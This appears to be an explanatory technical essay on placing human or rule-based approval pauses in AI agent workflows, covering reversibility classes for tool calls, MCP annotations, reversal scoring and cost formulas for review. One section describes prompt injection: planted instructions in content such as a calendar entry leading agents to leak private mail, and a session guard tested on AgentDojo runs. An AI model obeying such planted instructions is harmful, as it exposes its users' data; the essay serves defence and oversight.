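# Pausing AI agent workflows where the consequences of the next action change

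## What a stage boundary is and why an agent should pause there

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next. Many of its actions, such as reading files, writing a plan or editing a copy, change nothing beyond its drafts. Longer jobs eventually include an action that changes a live system, spends money or reaches another person. The point just before such an action is a stage boundary. An engineer can make the agent pause there until a rule, a second model or a person allows or blocks the action. Where the pause goes and what it can catch depend on how the system turns the model's output into an action.

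### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the task and its instructions as text. The model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, which is an operation carried out by software outside the model, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs the operation, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens, and its main product is often the code it has written along the way.

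Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Bolin uses the term for the loop and the logic that executes tool calls. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) also includes permission gates, rollback and retries. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, add limits on steps, cost and time, without which a loop can run indefinitely.

A language model cannot send an email on its own. It can only write a request, which the harness carries out. *Agentao* (2026), which describes one such harness, treats this separation as the key property of the design: the model may propose an action, and the software determines whether and how it runs. The harness can therefore pause between request and execution without the model's cooperation. However, a pause covers only the actions routed through it. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox (a set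 of limits on files and network access) covers only the tool for typed commands that Codex itself provides, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If an agent has a second, unguarded route to a database, a pause on the first route does little to protect the database.

Anthropic's December 2024 essay *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths set by a programmer, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. (The word "workflow" now commonly covers an agent's multi-step job as well.) When the paths are fixed, the programmer can put a pause before the step that needs it. An agent might reach the dangerous step at any point, or through a tool nobody anticipated, so the action itself has to trigger the pause.

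### One job from plan to release

For example, a company might store one postal address for each customer and want to allow several. It asks an agent to make and release the change. The agent writes a plan, then edits the code on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the shared code alone. It tests the new code and the data conversion on a copy of the customer database, then merges the branch into the shared code. Next it migrates the production database, the live one that the company's website reads and writes, by moving every address into a new table and deleting the old column. Finally, it emails the customers to ask them to check their addresses.

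Suppose the plan contains a mistake, and the conversion will drop the second line of every address, where people put their flat number. Someone who notices this while reading the plan only has to rewrite a paragraph. If they notice it on the branch, they edit the code, and if they notice it on the copy of the database, they make a fresh copy. After the merge, the old version still exists, but colleagues may already have built on the faulty code, so the repair involves them too. After the migration, the second lines are gone from the live database and parcels start going astray. Restoring the whole database from a backup would bring the lines back, but it would also erase every order placed since the backup was made. Once the email has gone out, there is nothing to restore. The best remedy is probably a second message cancelling the first, which *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for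 agents that operate ordinary desktop applications, proposes for mistaken notifications.

The mistake is the same each time. While the work consists of a plan, a branch and a copy, whoever finds the mistake can discard the faulty part and redo it without any customer needing to know. A stage is a series of actions like these, whose mistakes can be fixed in the same kind of way with similar effort. A stage boundary is the point just before an action whose consequences differ in kind from those of the actions before it. The address job has stage boundaries before the merge, the migration and the email.

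These definitions separate stages by how mistakes can be repaired, but not everyone uses the word "stage" this way. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a procedure in which coding agents interview the user and record a decision in one stage, write the plan in another, and execute it in a later one. The product of each stage has to pass a gate before the next begins. The first two stages both produce documents that someone can rewrite, so by the repair test they are a single stage, and the gate between them improves the work but does not limit damage.

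### Effects

An effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the model. Saving a file on a branch and sending an email are both effects, so an effect alone does not mark a boundary. With a database, the moment that matters is at least clear. The agent has to pause before the commit, which *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) defines as the moment a write executes and the data change. In the paper's example, the agent calls the cancellation tool and the database records the reservation as cancelled.

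The effects of a commit may continue without the agent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) traces an invoice whose status changes from pending to paid. The task owner asks for the change, the agent phrases it as an operation, a connector turns the operation into a database command, and the database executes it. The "paid" status remains after the process that set it ends, and the response may start further work. A trigger, a database rule that runs when data change, may also insert a notification while every component reports success.

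A workflow can still fail when each action in it is correct. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent booking a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but the total is 1,600 euros. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. The stage boundary was just before the flight booking, and a pause there would have let someone add the two prices before the agent booked anything.

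### Two meanings of "checkpoint"

"Checkpoint" has two meanings in software manuals, which are easy to confuse because both occur in the same systems. In Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system*, a checkpoint is a predefined point where the agent stops and waits for a person to review its work. In one example, an agent strips health information from patient records, then waits for a compliance officer to validate the data and approve their release. In Microsoft's manual for its Agent Framework, a checkpoint is a snapshot that the software stores at the end of each round of steps, without anyone making a decision, so that the job can later continue from there. Anthropic has used the word both ways. In its 2024 essay, agents "pause for human feedback at checkpoints", while the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, uses the word for the file snapshots that the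 software takes before each user prompt.

From here on, "checkpoint" means a pause at which a rule, a model or a person decides whether the next action may run. A job's "saved state" is the stored record from which it can resume.

A manager who hears that the agent "creates a checkpoint before the migration" may wrongly assume that someone will review the migration or that it can be undone. Claude Code's snapshots cover only the edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. A rewind does not restore a remote database or files that a typed command changed. Rerunning a job from a snapshot can also repeat actions outside the system. In LangGraph, a software library for building agents, every step after the chosen snapshot runs again, and LangChain, the company behind it, says this includes requests to outside services. If an operator returns to a snapshot taken before a customer email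 was sent and resumes the job, the agent will send the email again unless something else prevents it.

A pause of any length depends on saved state. A Microsoft post on human approval gives several reasons. An alert may fire at two in the morning, when the engineer on call would rather wait and study it at a desk. The process may restart in the meantime. The security team may have to sign off, or it may be Friday evening and the window for changes opens on Monday. LangGraph calls its version of the pause an interrupt. LangChain says that when one occurs, the software saves the state and waits indefinitely.

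### Why the boundary is the place to stop

A pause at a stage boundary gives a reviewer the last chance to catch earlier mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and it doesn't interrupt the drafting. If the agent paused after every action, most reviews in the address job would cover a file read or a draft edit. A person who has approved two hundred of these is likely to approve the next call from habit (approval fatigue), even if it is the migration. A pause after the action would also come too late for the email, which would already have been sent. A single review at the end of the job takes less of the reviewer's time, but by then customers have read the email and the review can only establish what went wrong. It also lets a flaw in the plan spread to everything the agent builds on it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, present this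 as a dilemma between reflexive approval and irreversible damage.

### From request to recovery

When an action reaches a boundary, the harness follows a fixed order: it classifies the action, stops it, submits it for a check, holds or releases it, and resumes the job. If something breaks, a recovery step follows.

An action must be classified from its request alone. In *Agentao*, a request contains an identifier, the tool's name, its arguments, the capability that the name refers to and some metadata for permission checks. The name alone is often misleading, because the command that converts addresses on the copy and the one that converts them in production may differ only in the argument that gives the database's location. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how much damage a wrong one does and whether anyone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that having an undo command is not enough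 reason to let the agent proceed alone.

If the action crosses a boundary, the harness stores the job's state and the pending request instead of running the action. Zhou and colleagues describe three common arrangements. The harness may ask before every potentially consequential action, let the agent act and show the result before anything becomes final, or let it run until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Reviewing after the action works for the branch, which can still be discarded, but not for the email, which has already been sent. A workflow can also stop when an agent detects a change that should not have happened. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, the lead agent records the path, size and modification time of every file in a resources folder before each round of work, and a change outside the permitted set should halt the round. The agent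 is also instructed not to undo the change on its own.

In the check that follows, a rule can establish that the conversion passed its tests on the copy and that a recent backup exists. A person, or perhaps a second model, should judge whether the email makes sense to a customer. Huang and Zhou apply rules first. Prohibitions have absolute priority, permissions let low-risk actions through, and only the remaining actions reach a human.

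The prepared migration waits while the check runs and executes only once it is approved. A refusal can go back to the model as the result of its tool call, so that the agent looks for another option. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the workflow stops or withholds the commit if no option within policy remains, which the paper calls the gate of last resort. Some actions cannot be held at all. For example, Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating on someone's behalf cannot learn how the other side reacts until it has sent an offer.

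To resume, the harness loads the saved state and carries out the approved action, but conditions may have changed during the pause. If the agent prepared the migration on Friday and the approval arrives on Monday, some customers will have changed their addresses over the weekend, and Friday's tests will have run on data that is now out of date.

Recovery starts with finding out what happened. Suppose the process dies halfway through the customer emails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a drill for such cases: stop the process after several steps, delete nothing, and see whether a replacement can tell from the stored record alone which work is complete, which is pending and which outside effects are uncertain. Trofimov and Novikov distinguish events in the world from what the software has observed of them. The mail service either sent a given message or did not, and "unknown"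 describes only the harness's record. If the harness treats "unknown" as failure and repeats the call, some customers may get the message twice, while treating it as success may mean some never get it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts three outcomes from the recovering run: it returns the result already on record, brings the outside system to the same state as before, or stops and reports that the state is unknown.

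## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

The harness has to tell from a request alone whether the next action crosses a stage boundary. That depends largely on how fully the action can be undone. An agent can restore an overwritten draft exactly from a saved copy. It can cancel a hotel booking, but may lose the fee. It cannot take back a message that a customer has already read. In *Can You Undo It?*, Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and supply software that assigns a class to each tool call before it runs.

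### The five classes

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no outside state within a declared boundary | Act without asking | Listing the code changes queued for the next saved version |
| R1, restorable | The prior state is on record, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside its control has seen the change | Act, then notify | Saving a version of the code with Git, a version-control program |
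| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the actor accepts, at a bounded and knowable cost | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class includes changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved text |
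| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: the action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or offset | Never act alone | Emailing a customer |

By default, the software asks for approval for actions classed R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 to the harness's existing permissions. A person can still authorize an R4 action. Each class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the scheme doesn't cover malfunctioning tools. If a call has several effects, the hardest one to recover from determines its class.

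Creating a table is R2 because deleting it can leave something behind. In SQLite, a small database program, creating a table that numbers its own rows also creates an internal table, which remains, empty, after the agent deletes the first. Compensation differs from restoration in that someone has to accept the remaining difference, even one that hardly anyone would mind. A payment is R2 only if it can be refunded and the operator knows that the refund covers all the consequences.

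R1 lets the agent change something without asking first, so it has three strict conditions. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full prior state. The agent must already be authorized to restore that state without anyone's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The address migration can meet the first condition and fail the other two. A backup made just before the migration may contain every flat number. But if only the database administrator can restore that backup, the agent lacks the authority to undo the migration, which is then R3 at best. Once a courier has collected a parcel with a shortened address, an outsider has acted on the change, and restoring the database won't bring the parcel back.

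Because of the third condition, Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. They treat incidental notifications differently. If closing a support ticket alerts its followers, the class depends on whether the agent can reopen the ticket. They concede that this distinction needs clearer guidance, and a cautious operator might reasonably class both cases as R4.

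### From a request to a class

A single database tool may list addresses or delete them, depending on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assign a tool a base class according to the broadest effect it can have, then write rules that lower the class for particular forms of the arguments. The software applies the first matching rule. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class applies.

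A lowering rule should describe a safe form precisely, because checking for dangerous words isn't enough. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. Such details are easy to miss. An AI assistant that helped with the study recommended R0 for a browser tool called browser_find and overlooked an option that names an output file.

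Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 combinations of rules and inputs through the software, and it returned the expected class every time. Because they had derived the expected classes from the same rules, the result shows that the software follows its rules but not whether the rules are right.

A backup can lower an action's class. The operator declares which state to save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy, and the harness must confirm the copy before the call runs. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class. The classifier checks only the declaration and the confirmation. It doesn't make the backup or verify that it is complete. The paper's recovery experiments also show that restoring an old state can erase work done since the backup.

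A saved copy lowers an action's class only for what the copy can restore. It does not lower the class of a payment, a change to someone's access rights or an automation triggered by editing the file. A disclosure stays at R4 regardless of what the operator has saved, because a backup does not remove the recipient's copy.

### Labels that come with the tools

All this depends on records that someone has to write, and an agent's tools often come from many different suppliers. Most of the tools in these studies use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, and the harness calls them on the agent's behalf.

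A server can attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, to each tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool deals with outside parties such as websites. These annotations are only hints, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, so a harness should treat annotations from an untrusted server as untrusted. In practice, according to the post, most harnesses trust any server that someone has installed and make no further distinction.

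If a tool has no annotations, the protocol defaults to the worst case on all four counts. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 1,626 of the 2,766 tools (58.8%) on 195 working servers had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on all of them and 122 had annotations on none.

Waghmare and Sufi's software likewise puts a tool in R4 if it has neither a registry record nor trusted annotations. An unnecessary pause takes a reviewer a minute or so, while an unrecognized deletion may lose the data for good. Automatic detection is a poor substitute for this default. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), an audit of destructive MCP tools, two people listed the tools in 40 code repositories and found 319 destructive ones. The study's automatic extractor had flagged only 54 of these, missed 131 entirely, and found the other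 134 without recognizing them as destructive.

If the harness lets a destructive action through, the server rarely stops it. In the same audit, 87% to 91% of destructive tools had no server-side confirmation step, depending on which single repository the researchers excluded from the calculation.

### How well the labels agree

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 real tools from 20 MCP servers. They drafted and audited the registry with AI assistance, and its entries are still drafts. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. If these labels are roughly right, most tools either change nothing or can do something irreversible. However, each label describes the tool's broadest use, and most calls to a tool with a base class of R4 may be harmless.

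Waghmare and Sufi then compared the registry with the tools' own annotations, which they could verify for 481 of the 536 tools. They converted each tool's annotations into a class. Read-only tools became R0, other tools that deal with outside parties became R4, and the rest became R1 or R3, depending on whether their changes could destroy something. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter of those compared. Some of these differences were inevitable, because the annotations cannot express compensation and no combination of them yields R2.

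Where the two differed, the annotations were usually more cautious, with a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. If the harness paused at R2 and above, using the annotations would let 20 tools run that the registry would stop, and would stop 41 that the registry would let run. Ten of the 20 were annotated as read-only but classed as irreversible in the registry. The registry is a draft, so these counts measure disagreement, and either label may be wrong.

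A review of the registry found much more disagreement. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 tools and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The review was not independent, because Sufi was testing his own paper and, for all but the first nine tools, approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed.

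The review mostly confirmed the registry's labels in the lowest and highest classes, with 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. In R1 it confirmed only one of 31 and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences to assumptions about who might observe a change, who can reverse it and whether to allow for possible failures. These are close to the conditions for exact restoration, and a tool's description seldom shows whether those conditions are met. R1 is also the lowest class in which an agent changes anything, and under the suggested policy the agent does so without asking. An operator would be wise to test an R1 label on their own system before relying on it.

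### A scheme for users who change their minds

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) consider a different problem, in which a user changes their mind halfway through a job and the agent has to work out how much of what it has done can stand. They sort actions into four classes. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, the agent can undo the creation of a file by deleting it. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, can leave a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. For an irreversible action, such as a settled financial transaction, compensation is impossible or prohibitively expensive. The fourth class, which they call "idempotent", contains actions that change nothing, such as reading a file.

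The word "idempotent" can mislead anyone who uses Zhai and colleagues' scheme alongside the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Engineers usually call an operation idempotent if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Deleting a file qualifies, since a second attempt finds nothing left to delete. MCP follows this usage, and its reference page *ToolAnnotations implements JsonSerializable* applies the label only to tools that are not read-only. Zhai and colleagues' idempotent class also requires that the outside world stay unchanged, so a harness that treated MCP's label as equivalent would let an agent delete files as freely as it reads them. This requirement appears only in the statement accompanying their formula. The formula itself requires only that doing the action twice equal doing it once, which is true of deletion.

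The two schemes also classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. Both choices make sense for their purposes. If a dinner moves from indoors to outdoors, a second message to the guests probably fixes the problem. But if the first message contained another customer's address, a correction can't undo the disclosure. R4 is the safer class for deciding where to pause, because the harness can't always distinguish these cases.

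Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, which is the share of a job's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If six of eight tools qualify, the ratio is 0.75, and they conclude that at least a quarter of the job's actions can be expected to cause unavoidable losses if the user's wishes change. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with one tool for reading and one for emailing has a ratio of 0.5, yet it may read ninety-nine pages before it sends one email. The ratio can help someone compare sets of tools, but the harness needs the class of the next call to decide whether to pause.

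Their experiments give some idea of how much correct classes help. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, a new instruction contradicted the first compensable action the agent had already taken. One method undid everything and started again. Another went back only to the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new instruction. A second language model scored the results out of five, giving the restart 3.17 and the partial return 3.07, a difference too small to be meaningful. The restart discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for the partial return. However, the tools were simulated and already labeled with their classes, so the experiments don't show whether anyone could reliably classify real tools.

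### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed class with a search. For each tool that changes something, a person records in advance which call would reverse it and what would be lost. When the agent proposes an action, the software searches these entries and the current state of the database for a sequence of calls that would undo it, then scores each step between 0 and 1.

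Each step's score starts from a weight *w*, which is how confident the person who wrote the entry is in it. A step that restores the old state exactly scores *w*. A step that works only under some condition scores *w* when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A step that compensates scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* is what the compensation leaves unrepaired, such as a cancellation fee. Actions that use up something irreplaceable or reach an outside party score 0. The whole sequence gets the lowest step score, and the software blocks the proposal if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

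Suppose an airline's agent wants to change a customer's baggage allowance and rebook their flight. The weights here are only illustrative. The agent can change the allowance back on the same reservation, and with a weight of 0.99 that step scores 0.99. It can also rebook the old flight, but the customer loses the difference in fare. With a weight of 0.90 and a loss of 0.05, this step scores

0.90 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855.

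The sequence scores min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855, so both changes go ahead. If a larger fare difference raised the loss to 0.15, the second step would score 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, and the software would block the proposal. If the agent also wanted to email the customer a travel certificate, that action would score 0, and so would the whole sequence.

The score combines someone's confidence in an entry with the size of a loss, so it isn't the probability that recovery will succeed. The software never runs the reversing calls to see whether they work. Because the score is a minimum, it also doesn't add up losses across actions. Ten rebookings with the same weights score 0.855, the same as one, although the customers lose ten fare differences.

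Kang and colleagues tested the method with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks, attempting 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The average task reward, which measures whether the agent did the job correctly, rose in eight of the 18. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. On retail tasks it fell for five of the six, and the largest drop, 0.24, was for gpt-oss-120B. The software blocked that model's attempts to process returns of delivered orders 150 times, although a customer may be entitled to return an order even if the return is hard to reverse.

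In the airline tests, Kang and colleagues also tried a version that recognized only exact inverses. The airline records contain none, so it refused almost every change, but the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. The experiments therefore don't show that searching for a way to undo a change is better than forbidding changes. They do suggest that a low score is a better reason to pause and ask than to refuse. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm, but withheld its results because the surviving records conflicted.

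### Calls that are dangerous only together

An agent that can search a mailbox and open web pages can leak private mail, even though the first tool changes nothing and the second appears to change nothing. The Model Context Protocol post uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in what they read. Researchers have exploited this weakness with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. Annotations on a single tool can't reveal such a combination, because it depends on what else is available in the session.

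Waghmare and Sufi therefore added a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises a call to R4 if it could send data out, unless all its destinations are on an approved list. Such calls can include web page requests, since the requested address may contain the stolen data.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard on records of 2,158 finished runs, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs come from two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, in which some tasks contain planted instructions, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran the guard on the recorded calls to see where it would have asked for approval, then did the same with a simple rule that asks before every write.

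In the 29 runs where a successful attack could be traced to a particular call, the guard would have stopped that call in every one, and the read/write rule in 18. The guard seems to add few approval requests. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule.

But the small total is unevenly distributed. All 11 of the additional attack calls came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where requests in attack-free runs rose from 34 to 47. Requests fell from 28 to 24 in a set of office tasks and stayed the same elsewhere. People who work in the setting that gains the protection would therefore also see most of the extra interruptions. Both rules would also send reviewers many requests. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under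 the guard, and 118 under the read/write rule.

The 29 out of 29 figure is not a prevention rate. It leaves out 18 of the 47 runs in which planted instructions achieved their goal, because Waghmare and Sufi could not link those runs to a specific call. The guard's advantage over the read/write rule also depends entirely on treating web requests as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi counted these as ordinary reads, the guard stopped 18 attack calls, the same number as the read/write rule. The test also replayed old records, so nobody answered the guard's approval requests. A reviewer might have approved the harmful call, or the agent might have found another route after a refusal. A live trial could measure both.

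The same replay showed a drawback of lowering an action's class by backing up the file. Waghmare and Sufi simulated automatic copies for cases in which the agent added text to a file, and 15 cases met the conditions. Lowering their class removed 14 approval requests from runs with planted instructions and one from the other runs. The guard still caught the same 29 attack calls, and the files could be restored, but a reviewer who no longer sees these requests has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong with the run.

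### What reversibility leaves out

A refundable payment can still do harm. Suppose an agent charges a customer twice for an 800-euro order and the company refunds the second charge a week later. The payment may fit R2, because the refund is a known action with a known cost, but the customer's rent payment may have bounced in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi note more generally that a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it. They do not intend their classes to replace severity judgments, authorization or field-specific limits.

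*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions into twelve classes by both reversibility and consequence. Moving funds and filing a report with a regulator are both irreversible, but filing has its own class because it also has legal effect. Placing a hold on an account or blocking a card is partially reversible. The bank can unblock the card within minutes, but its owner may already have been turned away at a hospital pharmacy. The highest class covers an agent that creates other agents or passes its credentials to them. For reversibility, the paper lists this class as "amplifying" instead of giving a degree, because the main concern is how much more the system can do afterwards.

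An action that is easy to reverse can still be unauthorized. Opening a colleague's salary record, for example, changes nothing and would be R0, but the agent may have no right to see it. An action may also be hard to reverse and still be fully authorized, as with the returns of delivered orders. The financial profiles list permissions separately, as classes of action that an agent may take and classes that it must not.

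A call's class also stays the same however many people it affects or however often the agent repeats it. Emailing one customer and emailing all of them are both R4, and refunds of five euros and 50,000 euros may both be R2. The pre-approved budget that Waghmare and Sufi suggest for R2 can limit the total if it covers the whole job rather than each call separately. For emails and other disclosures, the harness needs a separate limit on the number of recipients.

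## Mapping the boundaries from planning to release

To decide where an agent should pause during a job, an engineer has to know whether anyone can undo each action, who sees it, whose authority it uses and how much it affects. The engineer can collect these facts and mark the boundaries before the agent starts.

### Listing the actions

The procedure begins with a list of every action the agent can take. Calls to the same tool need separate entries if their effects differ, as with converting addresses on the copy and in production. The list should also include what other software does with the agent's output, which a list of the agent's own tools would miss. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automations built with n8n, a program for connecting online services, found that most designs pass the model's output to an outside action without a human decision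 in between. In one case, the model only extracts fields such as a vendor's name and the amount due, but those fields affect where the workflow sends the item and what it writes to a database.

For each action, the engineer then records whether someone can undo it and for how long, who sees it, whose authority it uses, and how much it affects. The time available to undo an action is often shorter than it looks. A company may keep its backups for thirty days, but restoring the address database erases newer orders, so the backup can undo the migration without losing data only until the next order comes in.

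Authority means the account or permission under which an action runs. An agent changes authority when it edits a branch from its own limited account and then migrates a database with the administrator's password, even if each step is a single typed command. Huang and Zhou argue that the controls on an agent should depend on its authority to act. In their telecom example, the agent repairs minor network faults on its own but has to pass serious ones to a person.

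An action's reach usually increases gradually, so someone has to choose a limit in advance. For example, a company might treat any action that affects more than 100 customers as a different kind of action.

Finally, the engineer puts the actions in the order in which the agent would take them and marks a boundary wherever one of the four facts changes in kind. For the address job, the result looks like this:

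| Stage | Can anyone undo it, and for how long? | Who sees it? | Whose authority does it use? | How much does it touch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, branch and test copy | Yes, at any time before the merge | The agent and its reviewer | The agent's own limited account | One branch and a disposable copy |
| Merge | Yes, but with more work as colleagues build on it | Every developer on the project | Permission to change the shared code | The shared code |
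| Production migration | Cleanly only until the next order arrives | Customers and couriers, once parcels go astray | The database administrator's account | Every customer's address |
| Email | No | Every customer | The company's official mail account | Every customer's inbox |

The plan, the branch and the copy share a row because they form one stage. All four facts change at the migration. The email affects the same customers as the migration, but it reaches them directly and nobody can take it back.

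### When the name of a step misleads

A boundary can fall within one of the team's named steps. Suppose the test on the copied database also runs the code that emails customers. The copy contains their real email addresses, so the test will send them thousands of messages unless someone has disconnected the mail service. Sending those messages crosses the last boundary in the table, even though the agent's progress report still shows "testing".

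Merges can be misleading in the same way. Many teams set up merges to release new code automatically, and the release may also run the database migration. When it does, a pause planned between the merge and the migration will never happen, so whoever approves the merge has to check the migration at the same time.

The agent may change what a merge triggers. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a coding agent whose proposed change touches source files, tests and deployment configuration, and treats the merge as the irreversible action. If the agent has edited the deployment configuration, a merge that would have been harmless before the edit may now release the code. The engineer should therefore check the map again once the branch is finished.

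The opposite mistake leads to unnecessary pauses. Deploying to an internal test site sounds risky, but the agent is still drafting if no customer can reach the site, its data is invented, and someone can rebuild it in minutes.

### Whether a pause is worth its cost

The map shows where the consequences change, but some changes are too small to justify an interruption. A simple calculation can help. The rule below and its numbers are only an illustration. Pause when

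p × d × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the mistake, *L* is the loss that nobody can recover later, and *c* is the cost of pausing. Take *p* = 2%, *d* = 50% and *c* = $5. For a branch edit with *L* = $20, the pause is worth

0.02 × 0.5 × $20 = $0.20,

so the agent should carry on. For a migration with *L* = $10,000, it is worth

0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100,

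which easily justifies the $5. With these values of *p* and *d*, pausing pays once *L* exceeds $500.

*L* should cover everything one mistake can damage, so the rule should treat a customer email sent through 10,000 separate calls as one action.

An agent's own estimate of *p* is unreliable. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that an agent should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error), which is the same calculation with a check that always works (*d* = 1). They also tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against an actual 78%, but in individual conditions it was as much as 38 points too low or 27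 points too high. These models are smaller or older than today's best, and the tasks were yes-or-no predictions, so the errors may differ in size for agents that migrate databases. Still, a company would do better to estimate *p* from how often past actions of the same type turned out wrong.

The value of *d* matters just as much. If a tired reviewer catches only one mistake in fifty, the pause before the migration is worth 0.02 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $4, which is less than it costs. It makes sense to improve the check, since dropping it would leave the $10,000 at risk. *READY or Not* (2026) starts from a required level of reliability instead of a cost, so a weaker reviewer leads to more review. In its calculations, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to a person by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 deployment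 policies it examined sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

The rule also looks at one action at a time, although an early mistake can spoil later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the average cost per action:

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a).

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of reviewing one action, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed work. If *h* is greater than *c*, reviewing everything gives the lowest total cost. If *h* is smaller and errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − h) ÷ (2βh), capped at 1. In the paper's example, where *h* is a third of *c*, that share is 78%. The formula assumes that review removes all harm and that every action carries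 the same risk, so it can help decide how much to review, but the map is still needed to decide which actions to review.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a rule that needs fewer estimates. The agent asks a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Both rules would stop the migration, but they disagree on other actions. An email telling a colleague that lunch is at one is irreversible, so Roitman's rule stops it, while the multiplication gives a value near zero because almost nothing could be lost. A faulty price on the company's website may be easy to correct and cost nothing to publish, so Roitman's rule would let a confident agent publish it without asking. But if the shop could lose $2,000 in sales before anyone notices, the pause is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $20.

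With "or", one bad estimate can't cancel the other conditions. If someone puts *p* for the migration at 0.02% instead of 2%, the multiplication gives $1 and the agent goes ahead. An operator could reasonably use both, with a fixed list of actions that always require a pause and the calculation for everything else.

### A checkpoint on the plan

GitLab, which runs a platform for developing and releasing code, recommends putting the main human checkpoint before the agent builds anything. By the time the code exists, the agent has settled the approach, the scope and the assumptions. A reviewer may find errors in the code but will rarely throw out the whole approach. GitLab therefore suggests that a person review the plan and specify the acceptance criteria and the edge cases and failures that the work must handle. The code review can then be a lighter check that the agent followed the plan.

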